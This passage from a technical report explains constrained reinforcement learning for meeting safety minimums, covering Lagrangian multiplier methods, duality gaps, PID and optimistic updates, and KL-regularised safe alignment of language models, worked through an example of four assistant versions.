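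A change of units can have the same effect. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, trained a system to choose among three actions that earned different rewards on two objectives. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, it learned to take the action that was best for the second objective. When they multiplied every reward on the first objective by 20 and kept the weights, the system switched to the action that was best for the first objective, even though the second still had the larger weight. A minimum level also has units, but converting it doesn't depend on the other objectives. For example, a minimum of 90% becomes 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

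Weights become harder to choose as requirements accumulate. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that has to navigate to a goal while keeping a marker in view 90% of the time. Looking at the marker hardly interfered with navigation. Every penalty weight the researchers tried produced a policy that met the requirement, and many of these policies also navigated well. The researchers then added a requirement to stay out of lava, which interfered with navigation much more. Most combinations of weights now produced policies that broke a requirement or navigated badly.

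### The argument against fixed penalties

Engineers who train neural networks usually handle a requirement by adding it to the training loss, the quantity that training minimises, with a fixed coefficient, which makes the loss a weighted sum. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, argue that this is the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. They accept that fixed coefficients are justified for convex problems if the designer knows the right values, but they object that deep learning is rarely convex and designers rarely know those values.

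For some problems, no penalty coefficient gives the right answer. One example is to choose a number x between 0 and π/2 that makes cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the answer is the largest x that the limit allows, π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. The penalised version drops the limit and minimises cos x + c sin x. For every c of zero or more, the graph of this function arches upwards between the two ends of the range, so its lowest value is always at an end. The function equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which meets the limit but makes cos x as large as it can be. If c is 1, the two ends tie, so no value of c makes π/6 the minimum.

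That answer is in the same position as D. If we could choose each end half the time, sin x would average 0.5, which is within the limit, and cos x would also average 0.5, far better than 0.87. The example therefore works only if we must choose a single value of x. This is a fair assumption for deep learning, since a developer normally trains and releases one network. Ramirez and colleagues add that a developer cannot check in advance whether her problem has this shape, because that requires knowing the best attainable trade-offs near her limit, and finding those means solving the constrained problem.

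Where a suitable coefficient does exist, finding it can take many training runs. In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and required at least half of its weights to be zero. A coefficient of 0.001 left 84.5% of the weights in use, and a coefficient of 1 left 25.3%. They then searched between these two coefficients by repeatedly halving the interval on a logarithmic scale, and the next five runs left 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and 50.5%. They stopped at the seventh run because it was within one percentage point of the target, though it still narrowly missed the requirement. Gallego-Posada and co-authors had earlier solved the same problem in a single run with a constrained method.

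The paper's results for this task do not support its further claim that removing too many weights harms performance. Training accuracy was between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs. The drawback was computing time, about eight minutes a run, which would matter far more for a large model.

In a second experiment, using a fixed coefficient reduced accuracy. The task was to separate 400 points into two equal classes while keeping the average predicted probability of one class at 70% or more. The researchers tried 20 fixed coefficients from 0 to 100. The 14 smallest gave an average between 50% and 54%, and the six largest gave 75% or more. The researchers also tried a method that raises the coefficient while the requirement is unmet and lowers it when the average is above the minimum. They used the same 20 numbers for the size of each adjustment, and 15 of them hit the 70% target, with an accuracy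 of 84%. The closest fixed coefficient that met the requirement gave an accuracy of 74%.

Some fixed coefficient between 1 and 2.15 might well have worked, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote, and the adjusting method settled at 1.83. The experiment therefore shows that the right coefficient is easy to miss, but leaves open whether one exists. Raising the coefficient from 0 to 1 moved the average by about four percentage points, while raising it from 1 to 2.15 moved it by more than 20.

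Their last point, about accountability, would hold even if the right coefficient were easy to find. A requirement of S ≥ 90 is a true-or-false claim about the assistant that anyone can test. If the developer lowers it to 80, colleagues and regulators can see that she has relaxed a safety requirement. If she lowers w from 2 to 1.3 in the original example, safety also falls from 95 to 80, but the change looks like routine tuning. She can still measure S afterwards, but she has no stated level to compare it with.

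This is the strongest part of their case, but it supports stating a minimum level more than it supports any particular training method. For example, a developer who trains policies with a dozen different weights and refuses to release any with S below 90 is also using a minimum level, but searching for the policy by hand.

### Objections to the argument, and the replies

Ramirez and colleagues discuss five objections and largely accept one, that many quantities are not requirements. For example, a designer may want to discourage long answers without being able to say what length is unacceptable, and a hard limit would then impose a sharper cutoff than the problem has. They recommend penalties for such preferences and limit their thesis to requirements. Much of the practical disagreement is therefore about which quantities should count as requirements, which optimisation theory cannot settle.

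Two objections concern convenience: fixed penalties fit into standard training software, and moderate tuning often gives acceptable results. But a method with adjustable coefficients can use nearly the same software. In the two experiments above, it made each run about 5% and 2% slower, a small increase compared with the time needed to repeat the run seven times. As for tuning, an acceptable trade-off is by definition not the same as meeting a requirement, but this distinction will not persuade an engineer whose tuned penalty already meets the requirement.

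The fourth objection is that constrained problems can be hard to solve. In deep learning, the training algorithm estimates the constraint from small batches of data, and the noise in these estimates may make the process oscillate or diverge. The authors answer that the penalised problem is just as noisy and non-convex, and that penalties only move the difficulty to choosing the coefficient. This answer is incomplete, because their adjusting method also needed tuning. It found the right x on the cosine problem at every limit they tested, but only after they damped its adjustments, which added another setting to tune. Without damping, it oscillated or got stuck at one end of the range. They acknowledge in their conclusion that today's methods often don't work without such tuning.

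A network that meets its requirement on the training data may break it on new data. Defenders of constraints reply that penalties do nothing to prevent this either. That is a good argument against preferring penalties, but it doesn't help a user who wants the requirement to hold after release.

### The case for keeping the choice open

To set a minimum level, the designer must name a sensible figure before she has a policy. Abdolmaleki and colleagues doubt that she usually can. For instance, it is hard to know in advance how much effort a robot's motors will need for a task, so any limit on that effort is a guess. If the limit is too strict, no policy can do the task within it, and if it is too loose, it has no effect.

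Their algorithm, MO-MPO, uses neither weights nor minimum levels. For each objective, it finds a distribution over actions that would do better on that objective than the current policy. It then trains a single policy to match all of these distributions as closely as possible, and repeats. The designer sets a number ε_k for each objective k, which limits how far that objective's distribution may move from the current policy. A larger ε_k gives the objective more influence. Because the limit applies to changes in behaviour, the result doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, and multiplying one of them by 20 made no difference. ε_k limits an objective's influence, whereas the ε in the ε-constraint method sets a minimum level, so no setting of ε_k ensures that safety reaches 90.

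"A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization" compares MO-MPO with weighted sums on several robot tasks, training many policies with each method. It scores each set of policies by hypervolume, the size of the range of outcomes that at least one policy in the set equals or beats. For a simulated humanoid learning to run while saving energy, MO-MPO's hypervolume was about 18% larger than that of weighted sums. With the energy penalty multiplied by ten, MO-MPO's hypervolume was more than two and a half times as large, because the weighted policies no longer ran well. On a task of imitating recorded human movement, however, the weighted policies had the larger hypervolume. MO-MPO also needs a separate training run for each setting, so exploring the trade-offs still takes many runs.

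Hayes and colleagues criticise a common routine in which engineers write a single reward, train a system, look at its behaviour, and change the reward until the behaviour is acceptable. The engineers see only the policies their guesses produced, so the one they accept may be far worse for the user than one they never tried. As evidence, Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of a wet clutch, which has to engage quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second compared several ways of valuing speed and smoothness, and found better policies than the first.

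Their criticism of hand-tuned rewards applies only partly to constrained selection, which finds the best policy for the level the designer has set. That level can still be a poor guess. If the developer cannot mix versions, requiring S ≥ 96 instead of S ≥ 95 lowers helpfulness by 30 points, because C replaces B.

Exceeding a minimum also earns no credit. Suppose a fifth version scored 71 on helpfulness and 99 on safety. The requirement S ≥ 90 would still select D, giving up 9 percentage points of safety for one point of helpfulness. A weighted sum would rank the new version above D for any weight on safety above one ninth.

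Hayes and colleagues also ask who should make these choices. For a reservoir that supplies both electricity and irrigation, the government should decide how to balance the two, but an engineer who picks reward weights makes that decision for it, without knowing what effect the weights will have. An official can discuss a minimum level more easily than a weight, but she still has to set it without seeing how much it would reduce performance on the other objectives. If she has a set of trained policies instead, she can compare their results and switch to another if priorities change, with no new training.

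Some of the benefits they claim for separate objectives also apply to constrained methods. In one of their examples, a robot breaks a vase. If it has learned only a single score, it can report only that swerving would have lowered that score by 3.451. If it keeps a separate estimate for each objective, it can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. A system trained to maximise one objective subject to a minimum on another can also keep both estimates.

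Roy concludes that the choice of method should depend on what the user knows about her preferences. If she can rank her objectives, a priority order is suitable. If she can separate what to maximise from what only has to be satisfied, constraints are suitable. If she is unsure, producing many policies and choosing among them afterwards is worth the extra computation.

### Using constraints to fill in a Pareto set

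Constraints can also help to produce that set of policies. *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-stage algorithm called C-MORL. The first stage trains a few policies, each with its own fixed weights. The second looks for gaps by picking the Pareto-optimal policies whose neighbours are furthest away. It then improves each of these policies on one objective at a time, while requiring every other objective to keep at least a fraction β of its most recent value.

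Suppose we apply this procedure to the four assistants with β = 0.9. The weighted stage finds A, B and C. Starting from B, the second stage maximises helpfulness while keeping safety at or above 0.9 × 95 = 85.5. The best of the four versions is then D, which no weight could find. The procedure uses these minimum levels to search for policies, and they don't represent anyone's requirements. Each step sets the levels as a fraction of the latest policy's values, so an objective could lose 10% at every step and fall to 59% of its starting value after five.

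The older ε-constraint method solves a separate problem for every combination of levels on the constrained objectives. With nine objectives and ten levels for each of the eight constrained ones, that makes 100 million problems. The number of problems C-MORL solves grows only linearly with the number of objectives. In tests on ten standard tasks, C-MORL had the largest hypervolume on every task, including a building-heating task with nine objectives that three of the five rival methods did not finish within 100 hours. On nine of the ten tasks it also had the highest expected utility, which is the average weighted score that users with different weights would get from their best policy in the set.

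That last measure brings back the limitation of weighted sums. C-MORL takes a user's weights and assigns her the policy in the set with the highest weighted sum. It could find D in its second stage but never assign it, because at least one of A, B and C scores higher for every choice of weights. A user who wants the most helpful version with at least 90% safe answers would have to ignore the assignment step and apply her minimum level to the finished set herself.

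## Finding the policy by adjusting the weight on each constraint

No fixed weight on safety identifies the best mixture of A and B, but an algorithm can change the weight as it runs. It raises the weight while the current policy is below the minimum safety level and lowers it while the policy is above that level. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe this approach as perhaps the most commonly used algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning.

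### The Lagrangian

For one secondary objective with minimum level d, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J0(π) + λ (J1(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ is the weight on the constraint. For any fixed λ, L is a weighted sum minus the constant λd, which does not affect which policy maximises L. Maximising L is therefore an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with the single reward r_0 + λr_1.

Suppose the designer picks a policy and an opponent then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is feasible, J1(π) − d is zero or positive, so the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, and L equals J0(π). If the policy is infeasible, the opponent can push L as low as he likes by raising λ. The designer's best choice is then the feasible policy with the highest J0, so the constrained problem is the same as

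max over π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) ].

Algorithms usually work in the opposite order, fixing λ and then looking for the best policy. The dual function,

g(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ),

is the highest score that any policy can reach at a given λ. Write P* for the highest J0 among feasible policies. The policy that achieves P* also meets the minimum, so its score is at least P* at every λ, and g(λ) can never be lower than P*. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this upper bound as low as possible. The difference between the lowest value of g and P* is the duality gap.

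Each policy's score is a straight line in λ, and g is the highest of these lines at every point. That makes g convex, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill ends at its lowest point. The slope of g at λ is J1(π) − d, where π is the best policy for that λ. A downhill step of size η is therefore

new λ = max(0, λ + η (d − J1(π))).

Each constraint has its own multiplier, updated separately, which rises in proportion to the shortfall, falls when there is slack, and never goes below zero. The dual problem has only as many unknowns as there are constraints, even if the policy is a network with billions of parameters.

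### The algorithm at work on the four assistants

Suppose the developer starts with λ = 0, a step size of 0.1 and the requirement S ≥ 90. In each round, the algorithm selects the version with the highest H + λ(S − 90) and then updates λ.

| Round | λ | Score of A | Score of B | Selected | Shortfall in S | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 70 | A | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 80 | 75 | A | 10 | 2 |
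| 3 | 2 | 70 | 80 | B | −5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 75 | 77.5 | B | −5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 80 | 75 | A | 10 | 2 |

D scores 72 in every round and C never scores more than 58, so neither ever has the highest score. Round 5 starts with the same λ as round 2, so the choices repeat A, B, B from then on. Over one cycle, average safety is (80 + 95 + 95)/3 = 90 and average helpfulness is (90 + 70 + 70)/3 ≈ 76.7. These averages match those of the best mixture, although no single round selects the mixture.

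The average shortfall stays small because λ accumulates past shortfalls. Each round adds η times that round's shortfall to λ, so the total shortfall is at most the total rise in λ divided by η. Here λ never exceeds 2, so the average shortfall is at most 2/(0.1 × 100) = 0.2 percentage points after 100 rounds and at most 0.02 after 1,000.

A smaller step size doesn't remove the cycle. With η = 0.01, the algorithm selects A fourteen times in a row while λ climbs to 1.4. Then λ moves between 1.3 and 1.4, close to 4/3, where A and B tie, but the algorithm still repeats the choices B, B, A. Smaller steps also take longer. Ramirez and colleagues report that in their 400-point experiment, only the five smallest step sizes missed the target, because the multiplier grew too slowly to settle before training ended.

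### Why the right multiplier does not give the right policy

At the right multiplier, 4/3, A, B and all their mixtures tie with a score of 76.7, so knowing this weight isn't enough for the developer to choose among them. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári therefore warns against the "tempting conclusion" that finding the best multiplier reduces the problem to one with a single reward.

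He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even on average whatever she does. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win every round. Bob has nothing to gain by switching only if Alice also plays each move a third of the time. Similarly, the developer loses nothing by choosing A at λ = 4/3, but A's score drops to 70 if λ then rises to 2. B's score drops to 70 if λ falls to 0. The mixture with S = 90 scores 76.7 at every λ.

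An iterate is the policy and multiplier at one round. An algorithm converges on average if the average over all rounds approaches the solution, and has last-iterate convergence if the latest policy does. In the traced example, the algorithm converges on average but not in the last iterate.

The developer could still use the average by saving the policy from every round and drawing one at random for each question. With a large language model, this would mean storing and running many copies. Averaging the parameters of the saved networks would not give the same result, because behaviour does not change linearly with parameters. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that in practice developers release the network they have when training stops. If the developer stopped the traced algorithm at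 a random round, she would release A, which has a safety score of 80, about one time in three.

It would be natural to blame the sudden switches between A and B, but gradual changes don't help. Let p be the share of questions that go to A, and let the algorithm adjust p in small steps. The Lagrangian is then

L = 70 + 20p + λ(5 − 15p).

The slope of L in p is 20 − 15λ, and the shortfall that drives λ is 15p − 5. The distances from the solution are u = p − 1/3 and v = λ − 4/3. Since u changes at the rate −15v and v at the rate 15u, the pair (p, λ) circles the solution at a constant distance. With discrete steps of size α for both, each step multiplies the distance by √(1 + 225α²), so the pair moves away. At α = 0.01 the distance doubles about every 62 steps, until p reaches one of its limits. Li and colleagues use the general form of this example to explain why plain updates may converge only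 on average.

Researchers disagree about whether the policy or the multiplier should change faster. Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions, in which the aim is to take the first action as rarely as possible but at least half the time. He shrank one variable's steps as 1/k, where k is the round, and the other's more slowly, as 1/√k. Only the variable with the faster-shrinking steps settled at its best value. He therefore recommends changing the policy slowly and the multiplier quickly, though he had not seen a complete analysis of this approach. He says nearly all the papers on learning in constrained decision processes that use two speeds do the reverse, which he argues "just cannot work" because the policy keeps swinging between deterministic extremes.

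### When the duality gap is zero

The case for updating the policy quickly and the multiplier slowly depends on a theorem about the duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the lowest value of g equals P* if all rewards are bounded and at least one policy exceeds every minimum level by some margin (Slater's condition). The theorem also assumes that the designer can use any stationary policy, including random ones. The usual theorem about duality gaps does not apply here, because it requires concavity and expected total reward is not a concave function of the policy.

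The proof treats P* as a function of the minimum levels. The gap is zero if this function is concave, meaning that the best result at a level between two others is at least the corresponding average of the best results at those two levels. Paternain and colleagues take the best policy at each of the two levels and average their occupancy measures. Some policy has exactly this averaged occupancy, and its expected totals are the same average of the two policies' totals. It therefore meets the intermediate level and achieves the averaged value of J0, so the best policy at that level does at least as well. For the assistants, A is best when S must be at least 80 and B is best when S must be at least 95. At levels in between, the best result lies on the straight line between A's and B's results.

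Without mixtures, the theorem fails. The dual function is still 90 − 10λ for λ up to 4/3, 70 + 5λ for λ between 4/3 and 7.5, and 40 + 9λ for larger λ. Its minimum is 76.7, while D, the best single feasible version, scores 72. The duality gap is the 4.7 points lost by banning mixtures. The algorithm in the table would never select D, however long it ran.

Slater's condition also limits how large the multiplier has to be. Suppose some policy π̄ exceeds the minimum by a margin ξ, and let λ* be the best multiplier. Since the gap is zero,

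P* = g(λ*) ≥ J0(π̄) + λ*ξ, so λ* ≤ (P* − J0(π̄))/ξ.

For the assistants, B exceeds the minimum by 5 and gives a bound of (76.7 − 70)/5 = 4/3, which equals the right multiplier. C gives a looser bound of about 4.1. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) uses a bound of this kind to confine λ to a fixed interval while training on human comparisons. If no policy exceeds the minimum by much, ξ is very small, the bound is very large, and λ may have to increase a lot before the policy meets the minimum.

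The best multiplier also tells us how much helpfulness is lost for each extra point of safety required. Raising the safety requirement from 90 to 91 lowers the helpfulness of the best mixture from 76.7 to 75.3, a loss of 4/3 points.

Paternain and colleagues conclude that the usual algorithms converge to the optimal solution, which seems to contradict Szepesvári. But their convergence theorem bounds the value of g(λ), which can be close to P* while the policy is far from feasible. In the example with a step size of 0.01, g(λ) stays within 0.4 points of P* once λ has reached 1.3. Yet every third round the algorithm selects A, which is 10 percentage points below the minimum. The two sides can therefore both be right, because the multiplier settles even if the policy does not. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, a group that includes Paternain, later drew a similar conclusion. They cite the theorem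 to show that lack of convexity is not why weights fail in their example of the robot and the two sites.

### What neural networks change

The theorem covers every possible stationary policy, whereas a network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues measure the difference by ε. For any policy π there must be a setting of the network whose action probabilities in every state differ from π's by at most ε in total. If the discount factor is γ, the lowest value of the network's dual function is then at most P* and at least

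P* − (B0 + ΛB) ε/(1 − γ).

Here B0 bounds the size of the primary reward, B bounds the sizes of the secondary rewards, and Λ is the sum of the best multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the problem. With rewards of at most 1, Λ = 2, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.3, compared with a maximum possible total reward of 100. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because small errors in the policy change which states the system visits later.

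Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that many networks in use don't satisfy this assumption. A network that controls a robot often outputs only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network cannot choose between two different actions with probabilities of one third and two thirds. Language models are less restricted because they output a separate probability for every possible next token.

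The second assumption is that, for every λ, the learning algorithm comes within some δ of the highest possible value of L. The final error in g(λ) then includes δ and a term proportional to the step size η. It is hard to check whether training a large network meets this assumption, because L is not concave in the network's parameters and nobody knows its maximum.

They illustrate both effects with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid from left to right. The shorter route uses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with probability 99%. When the researchers computed the best route exactly for each λ, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they took a single learning step per round, the gap shrank more slowly. The gap grew as they forced the agent to treat larger blocks of squares as one state, and with the largest blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy.

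### Damping the oscillation

The oscillation in the traced example is familiar from other control systems. Stooke and colleagues identify the usual multiplier update as integral control, in which the response depends on the accumulated error. After a long period of violation, λ is at its peak when the violation reaches zero, so it pushes the policy well past the limit. λ starts to fall only once the policy is past the limit. In one of their training runs, the cost and the multiplier oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

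PID control adds two terms, so that the multiplier becomes

λ = max(0, K_I × accumulated violation + K_P × current violation + K_D × latest increase in cost).

The designer chooses the three coefficients. The proportional term (coefficient K_P) starts to fall as soon as the violation starts to shrink. The derivative term (coefficient K_D) responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit, and is zero when the cost is falling. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary update. The integral term cannot be removed, because without it λ would drop to zero whenever the constraint was exactly met.

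In the example with the share p, if we add K_P times the current shortfall of 15u to the multiplier, the rate of change of u becomes −15v − 225K_P u. The new term always pulls p towards 1/3, so with small enough steps the circle becomes an inward spiral. This works only because p changes gradually. An algorithm that finds the best policy anew each round would still jump between A and B, because every λ near 4/3, except 4/3 itself, selects one or the other.

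Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals among hazards. With the ordinary update, costs oscillated or overshot the limit in most of the environments. Adding a proportional term damped the oscillation for a four-legged robot with 12 joints at all four cost limits tested. Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillation, but it made λ jump between extremes and lowered the reward. The derivative term prevented overshoot in their noisy training runs. They set the coefficients by hand and left a rigorous analysis of the proportional and derivative terms to later work.

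Multiplying all primary rewards by 10 leaves the solution of the constrained problem unchanged, but it multiplies the best λ by 10, so the designer must scale all three coefficients too. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the cost gradient to the same size as the reward gradient at every step. Training followed almost the same course when they scaled the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10.

An older remedy, the augmented Lagrangian method, changes the score that the policy maximises. Its simplest form, for a constraint that must hold with equality, subtracts a multiple of (J1(π) − d)² from L. At λ = 4/3, where the assistants' Lagrangian is flat, this term makes the mixture with S = 90 the only maximum. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) shows that using a multiplier with integral and proportional terms is equivalent to this method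 when training takes one gradient step at a time, as is common in deep learning. The older method's formal guarantees then carry over to the newer one, but they may not outside that setting, and the paper recommends the explicit augmented Lagrangian.

This equivalence explains why the adjusting method solved the cosine problem in the previous section only with damping. Ramirez and colleagues report that any damping coefficient above a certain threshold makes the right answer locally stable. The guarantee is only local, so the algorithm still has to start close enough to a solution.

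### Optimistic updates and the last iterate

An optimistic update assumes that the latest change in the shortfall will continue. If s_t is the shortfall at round t, the multiplier changes by

η(2s_t − s_{t−1}) = ηs_t + η(s_t − s_{t−1})

where the ordinary update would use only ηs_t. Over many rounds, the first part adds up to the accumulated shortfall and the second to the current shortfall. Apart from the lower limit at zero, this is integral and proportional control with equal coefficients.

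Li and colleagues apply optimism to both the policy and the multiplier. In each round the algorithm first makes a provisional step in both, using the previous round's predictions. It then goes back to where it started and takes the real step, using the provisional policy to update the multiplier and the provisional multiplier to update the policy. They proved in February 2026 that this converges in the last iterate for a class of problems that includes the standard way of training language models under a constraint. After t rounds, the distance between the current pair and the solution is at most a constant times ρ^(t−1), where ρ is some number below 1. The theorem has these assumptions:

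- Some policy exceeds every minimum level by a fixed margin.
- All the reward models have bounded outputs.
- The objective includes a penalty for departing from a reference model, and that model gives every allowed answer a probability of at least some p_min above zero.
- The algorithm computes each update exactly, over the whole distribution of answers.

The third assumption is true of language models in principle, because they give every token a positive probability. But a 100-token answer whose tokens each have probability one half has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and the least likely answers have far lower probabilities. For real models, the theorem therefore holds with an extremely small p_min.

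The last assumption fails for any large network. For that case, Li and colleagues prove a weaker result, which requires that small changes in parameters make only small changes in the log probabilities of answers. The latest policy then approaches a region around the solution. The region's size depends on p_min and the error in each update, and the bound on that size contains the factor 2/(1 − ρ). If ρ were 0.99, errors from single rounds could accumulate to 200 times their individual effect. The result rules out endless growth of the oscillation, but it is little help in predicting how far a particular trained model will be from its minimum level.

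Their small numerical example has two possible answers. The first earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, and the policy may give the first answer at most 30% of the time. The optimistic method converged to the solution, while the ordinary method kept oscillating. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter language model, deliberately using step sizes large enough to destabilise the ordinary method. That comparison shows that the optimistic method tolerates larger steps, but not how the two methods compare when both are well tuned.

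### What a penalty for leaving the reference model changes

Developers usually train a language model π with a penalty that keeps it close to a reference model π_ref, the version they had before this stage of training. The penalty is β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where β is a positive coefficient and the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers y drawn from π. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

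Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use this penalty to reduce the search for the policy to a search for λ. Let r(x, y) be the reward for answer y to prompt x, c(x, y) its cost, and d a ceiling on the average cost. The problem is to

maximise E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c] ≤ d,

and the Lagrangian is E[r − λc] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λd.

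For a fixed λ and a single prompt, define the policy

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β) / Z(λ),

where Z(λ), the sum of π_ref(y) exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β) over all answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) − λc(y) = β log(π_λ(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z(λ).

Substituting this into the Lagrangian cancels π_ref. For any policy π, what remains is

β log Z(λ) − β KL(π ‖ π_λ) + λd.

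Only the middle term depends on π, and it is zero when π = π_λ and negative otherwise. So π_λ is the one and only best policy for that λ, and ties like the one between A and B cannot occur. Averaging over prompts gives the dual function,

g(λ) = β E[log Z(λ)] + λd.

The slope of the dual function is d minus the expected cost under π_λ. Its second derivative is the variance of the cost under π_λ, averaged over prompts and divided by β. This cannot be negative, so the slope never falls and the expected cost never rises as λ increases. If π_0 already meets the ceiling, the best λ is zero. Otherwise the algorithm looks for the λ at which the expected cost equals d, which it can do by binary search.

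For the assistants, suppose the reference policy sends half the questions to A and half to B, and β = 5. The constraint is a minimum on S, so the exponent is (H + λ(S − 90))/5. A's share of the questions is then 1/(1 + exp((15λ − 20)/5)).

| λ | Share of A | S | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 84.0 | 84.6 |
| 1.5 | 38% | 89.3 | 77.6 |
| 1.56 | 33% | 90.0 | 76.7 |
| 2 | 12% | 93.2 | 72.4 |

The mixture now changes smoothly with λ, and the right multiplier gives the right policy. That multiplier is about 1.56, higher than the 4/3 in the original problem, because it must also offset the reference policy's pull towards equal shares.

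The penalty lowers helpfulness when the reference policy includes inferior options. If the reference policy had sent a quarter of the questions to each of the four versions, the solution would still send about 17% to D and a few in a thousand to C, and helpfulness would be 75.7. A smaller β reduces this loss but makes the policy more sensitive to λ. At β = 5, the share of A falls from 73% to 12% as λ rises from 1 to 2. At β = 0.1, the same fall occurs when λ rises by only 0.02.

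This sensitivity determines which step sizes work. If the algorithm uses π_λ exactly in every round, ordinary updates converge near the solution when η is below 2β divided by the variance of the cost. In Li and colleagues' two-answer example, β is 0.05 and the variance at the solution is 0.21, so the limit is about 0.48. Their step size of 0.6 exceeds this limit. A step size of 0.2 would bring λ quickly to its best value of 1. Their general warning about the last iterate therefore applies mainly to methods that move the policy only part of the way to π_λ in each round or take steps that are too large.

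With several constraints, the exponent contains one multiplier and one cost for each, and the developer has to find all the multipliers. The dual function is still convex, but she needs a descent method instead of a binary search.

Calculating g uses only the reference model's answers and their scores, so Chittepu and colleagues draw several answers to each of a small set of prompts, estimate Z(λ) from them, and find λ without training the model. They search for λ only between 0 and an upper limit. The limit matters if the ceiling equals the lowest cost of any answer, because the expected cost may then stay above the ceiling at every finite λ. If the right λ is above the limit, the search returns the limit and the policy breaks the constraint.

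Once she has λ, the developer must still produce answers from π_λ. She cannot compute Z(λ) directly, because it is a sum over every possible answer to a prompt. She can approximate π_λ by drawing several complete answers from the reference model and keeping the one with the highest r − λc. Methods that steer the model token by token are further from π_λ, because the exact probability of the next token depends on every way the answer could continue. Chittepu and colleagues describe the calibrated λ for these methods as a principled heuristic that may not keep the expected cost at or below d.

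## Whether the minimum holds during training or only at the end

The multiplier algorithm traced in the previous section returned to A every third round, however long it ran. If each round's version serves real users for a day, one answer in five is unsafe on every third day.

A guarantee about a minimum level can promise that the final policy is feasible, that the total violation over training grows slowly, or that every policy tried along the way is feasible. A feasible final policy is enough when training takes place in a simulator or on recorded data. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mankowitz, Broshear and colleagues, 2022) describes a system trained to choose how coarsely to compress a video, maximising picture quality while keeping each video within a target bitrate. Bad choices during this kind of training don't affect viewers, because nobody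 has to watch the resulting files. Compared with the standard control method in the open-source encoder libvpx, the trained system made files 6.28% smaller on average at the same quality, and kept to the target bitrate better.

A live service needs more than a guarantee about the final policy, because people use the intermediate versions. If a single mistake does little harm, the operator may accept some early violations as long as they diminish over time. A dosing study needs the strictest guarantee, that the minimum holds throughout training, because each patient receives the dose the current policy recommends and isn't helped if the policy improves a month later.

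### When violations cancel

Theorists usually divide learning into K episodes. In episode k the algorithm runs a policy π_k from start to finish, observes the result and updates the policy. Two sums measure how well the algorithm does along the way, with P* again the highest J0 among feasible policies:

- regret: the sum of P* − J0(π_k) over all episodes
- cumulative violation: the sum of d − J1(π_k) over all episodes

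If a sum grows more slowly than K, its average per episode approaches zero. But the terms in these sums can be positive or negative, and for the repeating cycle A, B, B they cancel to zero.

| Version run | Helpfulness lost, 76.7 − H | Shortfall in safety, 90 − S |
|---|---|---|
| A | −13.3 | 10 |
| B | 6.7 | −5 |
| B | 6.7 | −5 |
| Signed sum | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of positive entries only | 13.3 | 10 |

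Policy A has negative regret because it is more helpful than any feasible policy, which is possible only because it breaks the constraint. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, call this effect "cancellation of errors" and define stronger versions of both sums that replace every negative entry with zero. After 3,000 rounds of the cycle, the signed violation is still zero, but the stronger version has reached 10,000 percentage points and keeps growing by 10 every three rounds.

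The signed sum is sometimes the right measure. If the constraint is an electricity budget, spending less on one day offsets spending more on another. Even for the assistants, if every round serves the same number of questions, the cycle produces exactly as many unsafe answers as D would. But the signed sum doesn't show that people who ask during A's rounds get unsafe answers at twice the permitted rate. For some harms, later caution doesn't make up for an earlier failure. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle that crashes into a wall in one episode and drives too carefully in the next.

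### How slowly the total can grow

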